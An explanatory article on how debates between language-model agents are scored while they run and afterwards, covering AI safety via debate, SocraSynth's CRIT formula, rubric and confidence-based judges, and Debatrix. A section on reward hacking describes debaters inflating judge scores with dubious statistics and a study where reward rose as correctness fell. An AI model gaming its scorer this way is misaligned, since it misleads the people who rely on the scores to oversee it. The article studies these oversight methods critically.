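# Scoring a debate between AI agents while it runs, and using the scores to direct it

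## How a debate between AI agents is run and scored

In a debate between AI agents, two or more language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) argue over a question in front of a judge. Each of these debaters defends either a side the experimenter assigned or its own answer. The judge, a person or another model, reads the arguments and decides which debater made the best case. In the earliest design, the judge gives a decision only at the end. In some later designs, the judge also scores the arguments after every round, while the debaters can still respond. Those scores can then shape what the debaters write next. For example, a debater that gets a low score on one point can be asked to argue that point better.

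### Why make AI agents debate

The idea comes from AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a weakness in training AI systems on human approval, which works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one, but an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for any person to notice. The paper proposes using a second system to find the flaw and show it to the judge.

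Irving and colleagues set up debate as a zero-sum game. Two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Their hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H that can only return yes or no for a question q. If one agent gives it a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) returns yes?", the class called NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the same judge can settle harder questions, of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x, y) returns yes whatever y the opponent picks?" With enough turns and perfect play,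 it can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments in which a total of 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI expert argue for one answer did not help. The gain from debate is real but modest, since guessing would give 50% and the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant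 by the usual threshold.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests one reason for such unevenness. In its version of debate, one agent proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The critic helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are few, so this explanation is still a hypothesis, though a good one.

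Other researchers use debate for purposes that have little to do with oversight, such as getting better answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reports that debate between models beat single-model methods on six reasoning and factual tasks. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this kind of debate from their own because the agents hold a round-robin discussion and then vote, with no judge to persuade. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) applies debate to building mathematical optimisation models.

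Another purpose of a debate is to evaluate a text. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an "Advocate" argues for the strengths of an essay, a "Skeptic" answers with its weaknesses, and a third agent reads both and marks the essay. *MADRAG* (2026) has a similar arrangement. Steering a debate requires a different kind of score, one for the debaters' own arguments.

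### One debate from opening to verdict

In an invented example, a town library asks two agents whether it should drop its fines for late books. Debater A argues for dropping them, debater B argues for keeping them, and a third model scores each side's case from 1 to 10.

| Stage | Debater A | Debater B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Fines keep poorer families away. | Fines bring books back on time. | |
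| First exchange | Collecting the fines costs more than they bring in. | The money is beside the point. Without fines, waiting lists will grow. | Running score: A 5, B 7 |
| Second exchange | The library can block a card until the book comes back. | A blocked card keeps away the same families. | Running score: A 7, B 7 |
| Closing statements | Blocking a card is milder than a debt. | A small fine is milder than a ban. | Final score: A 7, B 8. Verdict: keep the fines. |

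An exchange is one round in which each side speaks once. A running score is a score the judge computes after an exchange, while the debate can still change. The judge marked A down in the first exchange for leaving the point about waiting lists unanswered. A system that acts on running scores could now send A a directive, which is an instruction, based on the score, to develop or attack a named point. Here the directive could ask A to say how the library would get its books back without fines. A's second turn is the kind of reply such a directive is meant to produce. The closing statements are each side's last turn, with no reply allowed, and the judge computes the final score after them. The judge can use the final score to name a winner or to advise the library how much weight to give the result, but it comes too late to improve the arguments.

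In this example, B always speaks second, and earlier work found that this arrangement can bias the judge toward the second speaker. To avoid this, Carro and colleagues have both debaters write each turn at the same time, reading only the earlier rounds. They also swap the order in which the judge reads the arguments.

A score given partway through a debate can mislead, because the statements still to come may be the ones that matter. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then takes the lead by pointing out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who scored after each statement would have changed its mind twice, each time with good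 reason given what it had read so far. Irving and colleagues therefore do not stop the debate when the judge feels able to decide. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind with another statement.

### The SocraSynth proposal

*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) includes the idea of scoring a debate throughout and acting on the scores. It describes a debate platform that Edward Chang built at Stanford University. A human moderator sets the subject, and two language models argue opposite sides. They begin in a combative tone, and the system lowers their "contentiousness" setting from round to round so that they end up conciliatory. Chang scores the arguments with CRIT, his own prompt procedure, which rates the reasons and rival reasons in a text and combines the ratings into one score.

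Section 2.2 of the paper proposes that CRIT evaluate the arguments after each exchange of counterarguments and again after the closing statements. SocraSynth "can" then use these scores to steer the debate, "potentially" by asking a debater for a deeper counterargument on a particular point. Chang is describing something the platform could do, so this passage isn't evidence that he tried it.

The rest of the paper supports this cautious reading. Its pseudo-code calls CRIT after every exchange, but uses the result only to decide whether to continue. The loop ends if the new score is lower than the previous one, or once contentiousness has fallen far enough. The pseudo-code never sends a debater back to a weak point, and the prompt stays "Generate arguments" throughout. The introduction describes yet another arrangement, in which the evaluation follows the debate and the human moderator turns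 it into targeted feedback for both agents. In Chang's debate on regulating language models in research, the judges' scores he reports come after the closing remarks. In his later booklet, *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), CRIT assesses the quality of the reasoning, while the moderator shifts the tone of the debate according to measures from information theory.

The proposal also assumes that more argument on a weak point is worth having, which is not obvious. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judge did not do measurably better or worse, and a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, one round of debate raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54.1% to 79.3%, but further rounds added little and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. In *MADRAG*, a second round of debate over essay marks moved them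 sharply away from the reference marks.

By contrast, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, found that letting the proposer answer its critic raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. These experiments are a reason to doubt that more debate is better in general. None of them aimed the extra round at a point that a judge had marked as weak, so they leave open whether doing that would help.

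### Measuring, directing and selecting

The least intrusive way to use a score is to record it without letting it affect the debate. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) does this to compare agents. An adjudicator rules on each exchange between a challenger and the agent it challenges. The challenger scores +1 if its critique stands, −0.5 if the rebuttal stands and 0 if the matter stays open. The challenged agent scores −1, +1 and +0.25 in the same three cases. An agent's score after any round is the mean of all its results so far. For example, suppose an agent has one exchange per round. If it wins as challenger in the first round, defends a point that stays open in the second and loses as defender in the third, its score goes from 1 to 0.63 to 0.08.

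Directing a debate is more intrusive than only scoring it. When a score triggers a directive, the debater writes something it would not otherwise have written, so the next score partly reflects the effect of the previous one.

Scores can also be used to select a debater's turns or to train the debater. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N candidate turns from the model, has the judge score each one, and keeps the highest-scoring. Arcadia Alignment uses it in place of training because it takes less compute. Training adjusts the model itself, so that in every later debate it is more likely to produce turns the judge scores highly. Neither method requires the debater to see its score, because a separate process uses the scores to select turns or update the model.

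### When a higher score does not mean a better argument

In the library example, suppose the judge gives too much credit for statistics. Debater A, told to strengthen its case on waiting lists, adds three figures of doubtful origin, and its score rises from 5 to 8 even though its case is no better. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. It requires no intention to cheat, because any process that keeps what scores well will also keep what fools the judge.

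Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show this happening at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, although an opposing critic limited this. The researchers could see the fall because the problems had known answers. Known answers, called the ground truth, let researchers check whether a higher score goes with a better result. Kenton and colleagues used them only to evaluate the debate training. They reason that anyone who had correct answers for a task would train on them directly and would not need an AI judge.

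Ground truth also makes it possible to distinguish a debater's win rate from judge accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both sides of each question. Judge accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the correct answer. A debater can raise its win rate by becoming more persuasive on both sides without changing judge accuracy.

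The library's question has no ground truth, and neither do most of the questions SocraSynth is for. Chang says that CRIT rates whether an argument is reasonable, and he gives "Should Musk have bought Twitter?" as a question without a clear-cut true answer. For such debates the next best check is a held-out judge, whose scores the debaters never see and which nobody uses to select or train them. If A's score rises with the judge that sends the directives but stays flat with the held-out judge, A has probably learned to raise the first judge's scores without arguing better. *AgentTune* (2026), which covers the training of AI agents that use tools, also keeps its AI judge mainly for held-out evaluation, although its stated reason is that calling the judge at every step of training is slow and adds little.

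A judge whose scores go back to the debaters is not held-out, even if it is a different model. A held-out judge can still be fooled. The nearest evidence comes from programming, where *EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether hidden test cases catch cheating agents. On clearly specified problems, no outright cheat passed all the tests, but a failed hidden test could also reflect a gap in the test suite. Unlike hidden tests, AI judges tend to favour longer answers, as Elasky and colleagues note, and two judges with this bias would both reward a debater for padding its turns.

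## How the arguments in one exchange are scored

Debate systems differ in how they score the two arguments in an exchange. CRIT, the procedure Chang proposed for SocraSynth, splits a case into its reasons and asks a language model to rate each one. Other systems score the whole turn against a rubric, give points for each successful challenge, or measure how confident the debater was while writing. The choice of method matters once scores steer the debate, because it determines which changes to an argument count as improvements.

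### CRIT step by step

CRIT is older than SocraSynth. Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, introduced it as a template for critical reading, meant for research, opinion and news articles. The name stands for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template. It is a fixed series of prompts, which Chang sent to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Applied to debater A's case in the library debate, the steps would be:

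1. Find the claim. The first prompt asks for the conclusion of the text, with the hint that it may be in the last paragraph or near a word like "therefore". A's claim is that the library should drop its fines.
2. List the reasons. The prompt allows a theory, a piece of evidence or an opinion to count as a reason. A has two: fines keep poorer families away, and collecting them costs more than they bring in.
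3. Rate each reason. The model names the evidence for the reason and classifies it as a theory, an opinion, statistics or a claim from another source. It then gives two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how strongly the reason supports the claim (validity) and one for how far the source can be trusted (credibility).
4. Find rival reasons, meaning counterarguments. The model can attack the reasons with the lowest ratings, or it can look for counterarguments without seeing the reasons at all, which may bring out something the text omitted.
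5. Rate each rival reason with the prompts from step 3.
6. Combine all the ratings into one score.
7. Justify the ratings of every reason and rival in writing.

An eighth step is to consider how the arguments would hold up in a different setting, such as another decade or another continent. Chang intended it for students, and it does not affect the score.

If a reason in step 3 relies on a claim from another document, CRIT can find that document and run the whole procedure on it. This is the only point at which CRIT examines a source instead of asking the model how credible the source seems. In the pseudo-code, CRIT returns one number but a reason needs two ratings, and Chang does not explain how to get two from one.

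For SocraSynth, Chang gives CRIT a debater's position, its supporting arguments and a counterargument from the opponent. The judge can therefore take the rival reasons from the opponent instead of inventing them. But the step "find rival reasons" is unchanged in the pseudo-code, so it is unclear whether the judge may also add objections that the opponent never made. That would be a significant change, since finding objections in a debate is normally the opponent's job.

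### The pilot study

Chang demonstrated CRIT on a short passage from a critical thinking textbook, which argues that governments should regulate advertising aimed at children, as they do for tobacco and alcohol. GPT-3 identified three reasons in the passage: advertisers blur the line between cartoons and advertisements, children may not see the difference or understand that products cost money, and the advertisements often promote unhealthy food. It rated the first reason 8 on both validity and credibility, and each of the other two 9 on both. When prompted for a rival argument against the weakest reason, it answered that regulation would be difficult to put into practice, and rated this argument 6 on both. The final score was 75%, which Chang considers high.

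That figure averages only the three supporting reasons, whose ratings multiply to 64, 81 and 81. Chang's formula requires including the rival's 36, which would make the score 65.5. Chang attributes the omission to the rival's "low validity", but CRIT has no cut-off below which a rival is dropped.

The ratings themselves also look doubtful. GPT-3 rated the credibility of the passage's sources at 8 or 9 out of 10, though the passage cites none. The two ratings matched for every reason and for the rival, so both may reflect a single overall impression.

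All this comes from one passage and a model that is now very old. Chang used the pilot mainly to compare sending the prompts one at a time with sending them all together. The results were similar for short texts, but sending the prompts one at a time gave clearer output for long ones. He did not compare the scores with anyone else's ratings of the passage. A current model might well rate the reasons more carefully, but the way CRIT combines the ratings would cause problems even if every rating were accurate.

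### What the formula rewards

The formula multiplies each reason's validity by its credibility, adds up the products for all reasons and rival reasons, and divides by their number:

Γ = Σ (γ × θ) / n

Γ is the score, γ is the validity of a reason or rival, θ is its credibility, and n is the total number of reasons and rivals.

Suppose the judge rates A's point about poorer families (8, 7) and its point about the cost of collecting fines (6, 5). B objects that waiting lists will grow, and the judge rates this (7, 6). The products are 56, 30 and 42, so the score is 128 / 3, or 42.7.

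The cost argument is the weak one. If A develops it, perhaps by producing the library's accounts, the judge might raise its rating to (8, 6). Its product would then be 48, and the score would rise to 48.7. But if A stops mentioning costs, the score becomes the average of 56 and 42, which is 49, slightly higher than if A had improved the argument. The same can happen with other numbers, because developing a weak argument beats deleting it only when its new product is above the average of the other arguments' products.

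A also gains when B's objection gets stronger, which is backwards for a measure of how well A's claim stands up. If B finds good evidence about waiting lists and the judge raises the objection's ratings to (9, 8), the score rises to 52.7, the highest so far. A weak objection rated (2, 2) would have lowered it to 30.

The formula makes more sense as a measure of the whole debate. The pseudo-code for SocraSynth gives CRIT one side's position and both sides' arguments, and uses the result to check that quality has not fallen. For that purpose, a strong objection should raise the score. But a single score for the whole debate cannot show which debater needs a directive.

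Another possible defence, that the judge should rate how far a rival reason supports the claim, does not match the pilot and would still make credibility count in the wrong direction. This is the literal meaning of the prompts, since Chang reuses the wording of step 3 with the rival in place of the reason. A strong objection would then get a validity of 1 or 2 and lower the score. In the pilot, however, Chang read the rival's 6 as the strength of the objection and ignored it for being too weak. Even on the literal reading, an objection from a trusted source, rated (1, 9), would lower the score less than the same objection from a dubious source, rated (1, 2).

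The score also depends on how the judge divides the text into reasons. If it lists A's point about poorer families as two reasons, each rated (8, 7), the score rises from 42.7 to 46, although A has written nothing new.

The scale of the score is also unclear. Products of two ratings from 1 to 10 run from 1 to 100, which fits the pilot's 75%. In SocraSynth, Chang describes a score from 1 to 10 but still multiplies validity by credibility, and does not give a conversion. Dividing by 10 would turn the library score into 4.3, while taking the square root would turn it into 6.5. Dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the credibility ratings would give 7.1 and fit Chang's description of the score as a "weighted sum", but a case built entirely on poor sources would then score as well as an equally valid case built on good ones. The choice of conversion would therefore affect when a rule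 such as "send a directive when the score falls below 6" applies.

### Changing the formula

The table shows A's score under the printed formula and three alternatives. The last row uses a formula from *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, multiplied by 100 for comparison.

| Formula | At the start | A develops the weak reason | A deletes the weak reason | B strengthens its objection |
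|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIT as printed | 42.7 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Rivals subtracted | 14.7 | 20.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Average of A's own reasons | 43.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 |
| Average of A's own reasons, adjusted for their number | 28.7 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 |

The obvious fix is to subtract the rivals' products instead of adding them. B's better evidence then lowers A's score, as it should, and in this example deleting the cost argument lowers it too. But A's score now depends on how good B is. A debater with a poor opponent would look strong, and its score could fall either because its own case got worse or because its opponent's got better.

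Scoring each side separately avoids this. A's reasons average 43 and B's objection scores 42, and each number changes only when that side's arguments change, so it would be clear which agent to send a directive to. But averaging still rewards dropping a weak argument over improving it. A's average would rise to 52 if it improved the cost argument and to 56 if it dropped it.

Adding up the products without dividing would penalize deletion, but it would also reward piling up weak arguments. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* contains a compromise. In its system, each debater keeps a list of claims with strengths between 0 and 1. The strength of the whole position is the average of these, multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A position with only one claim therefore can't score above 0.5. If A's products become strengths of 0.56 and 0.30, its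 position scores 0.43 × 2/3, or 0.287. Deleting the weaker claim lowers the score slightly, to 0.56 × 1/2, or 0.280. With two claims, deleting the weaker one still raises the score if it is less than half as strong as the other.

Some reward for deletion may be justified. A debater that gives up a bad argument improves its case, and the same system suggests retracting the weakest claim as one possible move. But a formula that uses only the current ratings cannot distinguish giving up a bad argument from avoiding a hard question. To detect avoidance, the judge has to compare the latest exchange with the previous one and notice that A never answered the objection.

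### Marking a whole turn with a rubric

If the judge answers one prompt at a time, CRIT needs about a dozen prompts to score a case with two reasons and one rival. Scoring with a rubric, a fixed list of marking criteria, takes only one prompt. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) describes a rubric-based scorer built for a 2025 competition in which AI systems debated a simulated user. The judge receives the topic, an argument and the reply to it. It marks the reply from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria, with a short explanation for each, in a single response.

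The criteria come from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of good conversation. Quantity means saying enough but not too much, and quality means saying what is true and well supported. Relation means staying relevant, and manner means being clear.

The competition's official annotators recorded whether each reply passed or failed each criterion, so these marks can be checked against theirs. Miyaguchi and Johnston used six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all available in mid-2025, as judges. They compared the judges with the annotators using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a judge passes exactly the replies that the annotators passed. On quality, the six judges scored between 0.21 and 0.29. On relation, they scored between 0.88 and 0.90, barely better than the 0.87 of a baseline judge supplied for comparison. The baseline averaged 0.67 over all four criteria, higher than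 the best model's 0.64.

On every criterion, the baseline passed all the replies that deserved to pass, as a judge that passed everything would. If it did pass everything, 24% of all replies deserved a pass on quality. Only 15% to 18% of the replies that the six models passed on quality deserved it, so a reply that one of them passed was slightly less likely than average to deserve a pass.

The marks for the debaters may explain this. The six language models also took part as debaters, and the annotators passed only 2% to 31% of their replies on quality, compared with every reply from the organisers' own simple debating system. Yet the judges gave the language models higher marks on average. Miyaguchi and Johnston conclude that judges can agree that a reply is convincing even when the evidence does not support it.

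One reply shows a more basic failure. The topic was that the Earth is not flat, and the user said that photographs from space prove it is round. The debater was supposed to argue against the user, but it replied that some people think photographs are not enough and that measurements from ships and aircraft also show the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it argued for the user's side, while all six judges passed it on all four. A debate that acts on running scores would therefore have given that debater no directive.

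Miyaguchi and Johnston think quality is too broad a criterion and recommend separate marks for factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. CRIT already separates some of these, but its pilot suggests that when a judge is asked for two ratings, the two may not be independent. A rubric also gives one set of marks for the whole turn. If a reply contains one excellent reason and one terrible one, the marks alone do not show which to fix, so the system has to rely on the judge's written explanation.

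### Points for each challenge

The Agent Performance Score, the running average of points introduced earlier, records which challenges succeeded. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, a challenge must target a numbered part of the opponent's position, such as a definition, claim or piece of evidence. The opponent then writes a rebuttal. An adjudicator, which does not argue for either side, reads the challenge and rebuttal together and gives each side two marks from 0 to 1, one for logic and one for ethics.

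It combines the two marks using weights set by the experimenter. If the challenger is ahead by at least a chosen threshold, the critique stands, and if the defender is ahead by that much, the rebuttal stands. Anything closer is unresolved. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a challenger with 0.7 beats a defender with 0.5, but 0.7 against 0.65 settles nothing. The verdict then determines the points. The last column of the table adds up what the two sides receive:

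| Verdict | Challenger | Defender | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critique stands | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The rebuttal stands | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Unresolved | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The asymmetry is deliberate. By the paper's reasoning, a failed attack should lose fewer points than a failed defence, and surviving a challenge without conceding is a mildly good result. Attacking therefore carries little risk, since a challenger breaks even by winning one in three of its resolved challenges. The points also don't cancel out, so both debaters can finish above zero. Two debaters that challenged each other equally often and never resolved a challenge would each score 0.125.

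In the paper's main experiment, the result depended on what the adjudicator was considering. An "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", both run on OpenAI's o4-mini, debated whether free will exists, ten times under each adjudicator setting. The Empiricist scored higher in eight debates when the adjudicator considered only logic, and the Supernaturalist scored higher in nine when the adjudicator considered only ethics, although the arguments were broadly the same.

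The reversal is smaller than it sounds. Under the ethics setting, 73% of exchanges were unresolved, compared with 8% under the logic setting, because the debaters mostly argued about logic and gave the adjudicator little ethical disagreement to judge. The debaters' average scores were also closer under ethics (0.18 and 0.07) than under logic (0.25 and −0.07). Much of both debaters' scores under ethics came from the small bonus for surviving an unresolved challenge. Anyone using these scores to steer a debate should therefore also look at the share of unresolved exchanges.

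The verdicts are more useful for steering than the average. Each verdict shows whether a specific point was refuted or held up, and a directive could name that point. The average loses this detail and weights all points equally, so a successful attack on a minor definition counts as much as one on the central claim. A narrow win also counts as much as a decisive one, and a bad argument that nobody challenges doesn't lower its author's score.

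### The debater's own confidence

A system can also compute a score without a judge, from the probabilities a debater produces as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Researchers usually take the logarithm of this probability, so 0 means certainty and lower numbers mean less confidence. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −2.3.

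*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* tests whether these numbers predict the quality of an argument. GPT-4o-mini wrote arguments for and against each student essay. A separate judge, GPT-5-mini, gave every argument three ratings from 1 to 3, for following instructions, justifying its claims and citing the essay. The quality score was the sum of these ratings, or 0 if the argument had a serious failure such as invented evidence. The researchers then summarised each argument's log-probabilities in many ways, such as the median over the whole text or the spread among the first three tokens, and looked for the summary that best matched the judge's ranking.

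The best summaries correlated only modestly with the quality of the arguments. Their rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, were 0.38 and 0.32 for the Advocate's arguments in the two sets of essays, and 0.21 and 0.20 for the Skeptic's critiques. Confidence was better at detecting serious failures by the Advocate. Given one argument with such a failure and one without, the best summary would rank the pair correctly about 85% of the time in one set and 76% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. For the Skeptic, the figures were only 64% and 63%.

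Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried many summaries and reported the best ones on the same data. For the Advocate, the best summary was the median over the whole text in one set and the spread among the first three tokens in the other, so someone starting a new debate would not know which to use. The judge also gave 93% of arguments the top mark for citing the essay, which left little variation to predict. The researchers did not check the judge's marks against human ones.

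*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.335 for supporting arguments and 0.177 for critiques. These are averages of the best results in the other paper, which was by the same researchers and used the same essays and models, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. Keramati and colleagues propose to extend the work to mathematics and factual questions, where known answers would give a firmer test, but they report no results for either.

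The result for critiques may be weaker because of the kind of mistake the Skeptic made. Its most common failure was to comment on the placeholders that hide names and numbers in the essays, despite instructions to ignore them, and a model can do that with complete confidence. The Advocate's serious failures more often involved describing features that the essay did not have, which the researchers suggest produces less probable words. The weaker result for critiques is a limitation for debate because much of what each side writes after the opening is criticism of the other.

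Confidence also measures how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it, which is different from how good the argument is. A debater can be more confident in a familiar bad argument than in a good one it has rarely seen. Confidence takes almost no extra computation to collect when the probabilities are available, so it is best used to pick out turns for the judge to examine more closely.

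## Scores given after the closing statements

A running score can reflect only what the debaters have said so far. This limit matters most when a debater drops a point. In the library debate, A drops its point about the cost of collecting fines once B has dismissed it. After the first exchange, the judge can't tell whether A has given up the point or will return to it. After the closing statements, A has no turns left, so the judge can treat the point as abandoned.

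A score given at the end of a debate can also reflect concessions made too late to affect an earlier score. In one of Chang's SocraSynth experiments, GPT-4 and Google's Bard tried to diagnose a patient with yellow skin, dark urine and a past blood transfusion. GPT-4 suggested hepatitis and Bard suggested jaundice. When the moderator asked Bard to defend its answer, Bard argued that jaundice was the more specific diagnosis, but it later accepted hepatitis because jaundice is a symptom that hepatitis can cause.

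Concessions in SocraSynth are hard to interpret, though, because the moderator can produce them by lowering the contentiousness setting. When Chang lowered it to 0.3 in his debate on regulating language models, the debater in favour of regulation began to propose community standards as an alternative to strict privacy laws, as its opponent had been doing. If a judge counted this as a win for the opponent, the score would partly reflect the moderator's setting.

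A final score can also reflect whether a debater's position is consistent. A opens the library debate by objecting that fines keep poorer families away, and later proposes blocking borrowers' cards, which B says would keep the same families away. A judge scoring the second exchange can see the conflict, but can't tell whether A resolves it until the closing statements.

### Reading afresh or combining earlier scores

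To get a final score, a system can have the judge read the whole transcript afresh, or it can combine the assessments from each exchange. Combining the scores takes little compute but is crude. A's running scores of 5 and 7 average 6, against 7 for B, so A still loses points for ignoring waiting lists in the first exchange, even though it answered that objection in the second. Using only the last running scores gives a tie at 7, but may miss the argument about costs that A dropped. A fresh reading can avoid both problems if the judge can keep track of a long transcript and doesn't give too much weight to what it read last.

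### Chang's debate on regulating language models

In Chang's main example, two copies of GPT-4 debated whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research, with A in favour and B against. They agreed on five topics, argued for four rounds and then gave closing statements on each topic. The judges were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that have long since been superseded. Each read the finished debate afresh and marked both sides out of 10 on every topic, so a side could score at most 50 from each judge.

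The judges did this twice, first with A's case as the argument and B's as the counterargument, then with the roles reversed.

| Judge | A argues, B counters | B argues, A counters |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | A 37, B 32 | A 38, B 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | A 36, B 33 | A 39, B 36 |
| GPT-4 | A 39, B 32 | A 38, B 33 |

Chang writes that A won with all three judges in both arrangements, and that this supports confidence in CRIT, but text-davinci-003 scored the second arrangement as a tie. A's total score across the two arrangements is still higher with every judge, so the overall result is fairly stable.

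These totals are also simpler than the CRIT formula, which uses both validity and source credibility. The judges' written evaluations, which Chang prints for the first arrangement, rate only validity.

Reversing the roles was a sensible precaution, because the prompts put a burden of proof on whichever side counters. The judges must first state the document's main claim, and in the first arrangement all three gave A's position. GPT-3.5 then decided for A partly because B "does not fully refute the necessity of regulation". But B could have won without fully refuting it, by showing that regulation would do more harm than good.

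The effect was largest for text-davinci-003, which raised its score for B on data privacy from 5 to 9 once B became the side making the argument. Chang appears to have used the same debate both times, in which case B's words had not changed.

The judges agreed much less about individual topics. This table shows A's marks, first with A arguing and then with A countering:

| Topic | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
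|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and innovation | 8, 7 | 8, 7 | 8, 8 |
| Data privacy | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Outside oversight | 9, 8 | 6, 8 | 7, 7 |
| Equal access to resources | 6, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 7 |
| Global rules | 7, 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 |

In the first arrangement, text-davinci-003 scored A highest on oversight and lowest on equal access. GPT-3.5 scored A lowest on oversight, and GPT-4 scored A lowest on oversight and global rules, which tied. Averaging the two arrangements doesn't remove the disagreement, since oversight is still A's best topic for text-davinci-003 and its worst for the other two judges.

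This disagreement hardly affects who is named the winner, but it matters a great deal for steering a debate, because a directive has to be about a specific point. If these had been running scores, one judge would have told A to work on oversight and another would have told A that oversight was its strongest topic.

The written reasons are not much more reliable. When text-davinci-003 explained why A won, it listed A's 7 on global rules as a strength, although it had given B an 8 on the same topic.

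The judges' summaries follow the closing statements point by point, so Chang may have shown the judges little else. If so, they could not have noticed what A dropped. In the second round, A proposed that small institutions pay lower compliance fees, and B objected that such schemes tend to favour large, well-connected institutions. In its closing statement, A proposed only an unspecified "mechanism" for reducing the burden, but GPT-3.5 still gave it credit for suggesting ways around the problem. Scoring only the closing statements loses the main advantage of scoring at the end.

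Chang also says that the judges are different models from the debaters, but here GPT-4 was both a debater and a judge. This probably didn't favour either side, since both debaters were GPT-4. But one judge may have shared the debaters' blind spots, and the other two judges came from the same company.

### Taking notes on each speech

In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a language model judges a debate by combining written analyses instead of numbers. It analyzes each speech in turn, with access to its analyses of the earlier speeches but not the speeches themselves. After the last speech, it uses these analyses to assess the whole debate and name a winner. Debatrix does this separately for several aspects of the debate, such as the arguments, the sources and the language, and then merges the results.

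The hardest test used 22 debates between people at major university competitions. In each debate, four teams give a total of eight speeches, and the judge has to pick the best team. The debates average about 15,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues ran each method three times on every debate, for 66 attempts per method. An attempt could fail to finish if the text was too long for the model.

| Method | Model | Verdicts completed | Correct, out of all attempts |
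|---|---|---|---|
| Whole debate at once | GPT-3.5 | 14% | 0% |
| Whole debate at once | GPT-4 | 100% | 35% |
| Whole debate, separate aspects | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 12% |
| Speech by speech, all aspects together | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Speech by speech, separate aspects, earlier speeches in full | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 36% |
| Debatrix (as above, with notes instead of earlier speeches) | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 52% |

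Debatrix did best, and with a weaker model than GPT-4, but its score of 52% was not far above chance. Picking a team at random would be right 43% of the time, because sixteen of the debates had two winning teams and Liang and colleagues accepted either. GPT-4 did worse than chance. A judge that always chose the second team to speak would have scored 73%.

The table also gives little evidence that reading speech by speech helps by itself. That method was right only 30% of the time when one analysis covered every aspect. The benefit of the notes is uncertain too. The version that kept the earlier speeches in full got 24 of its 44 completed verdicts right (55%), though the debates it completed may have been easier. The notes may have helped mainly by making long debates fit within GPT-3.5's context limit. Current models can read far more text at once, so that benefit has largely disappeared.

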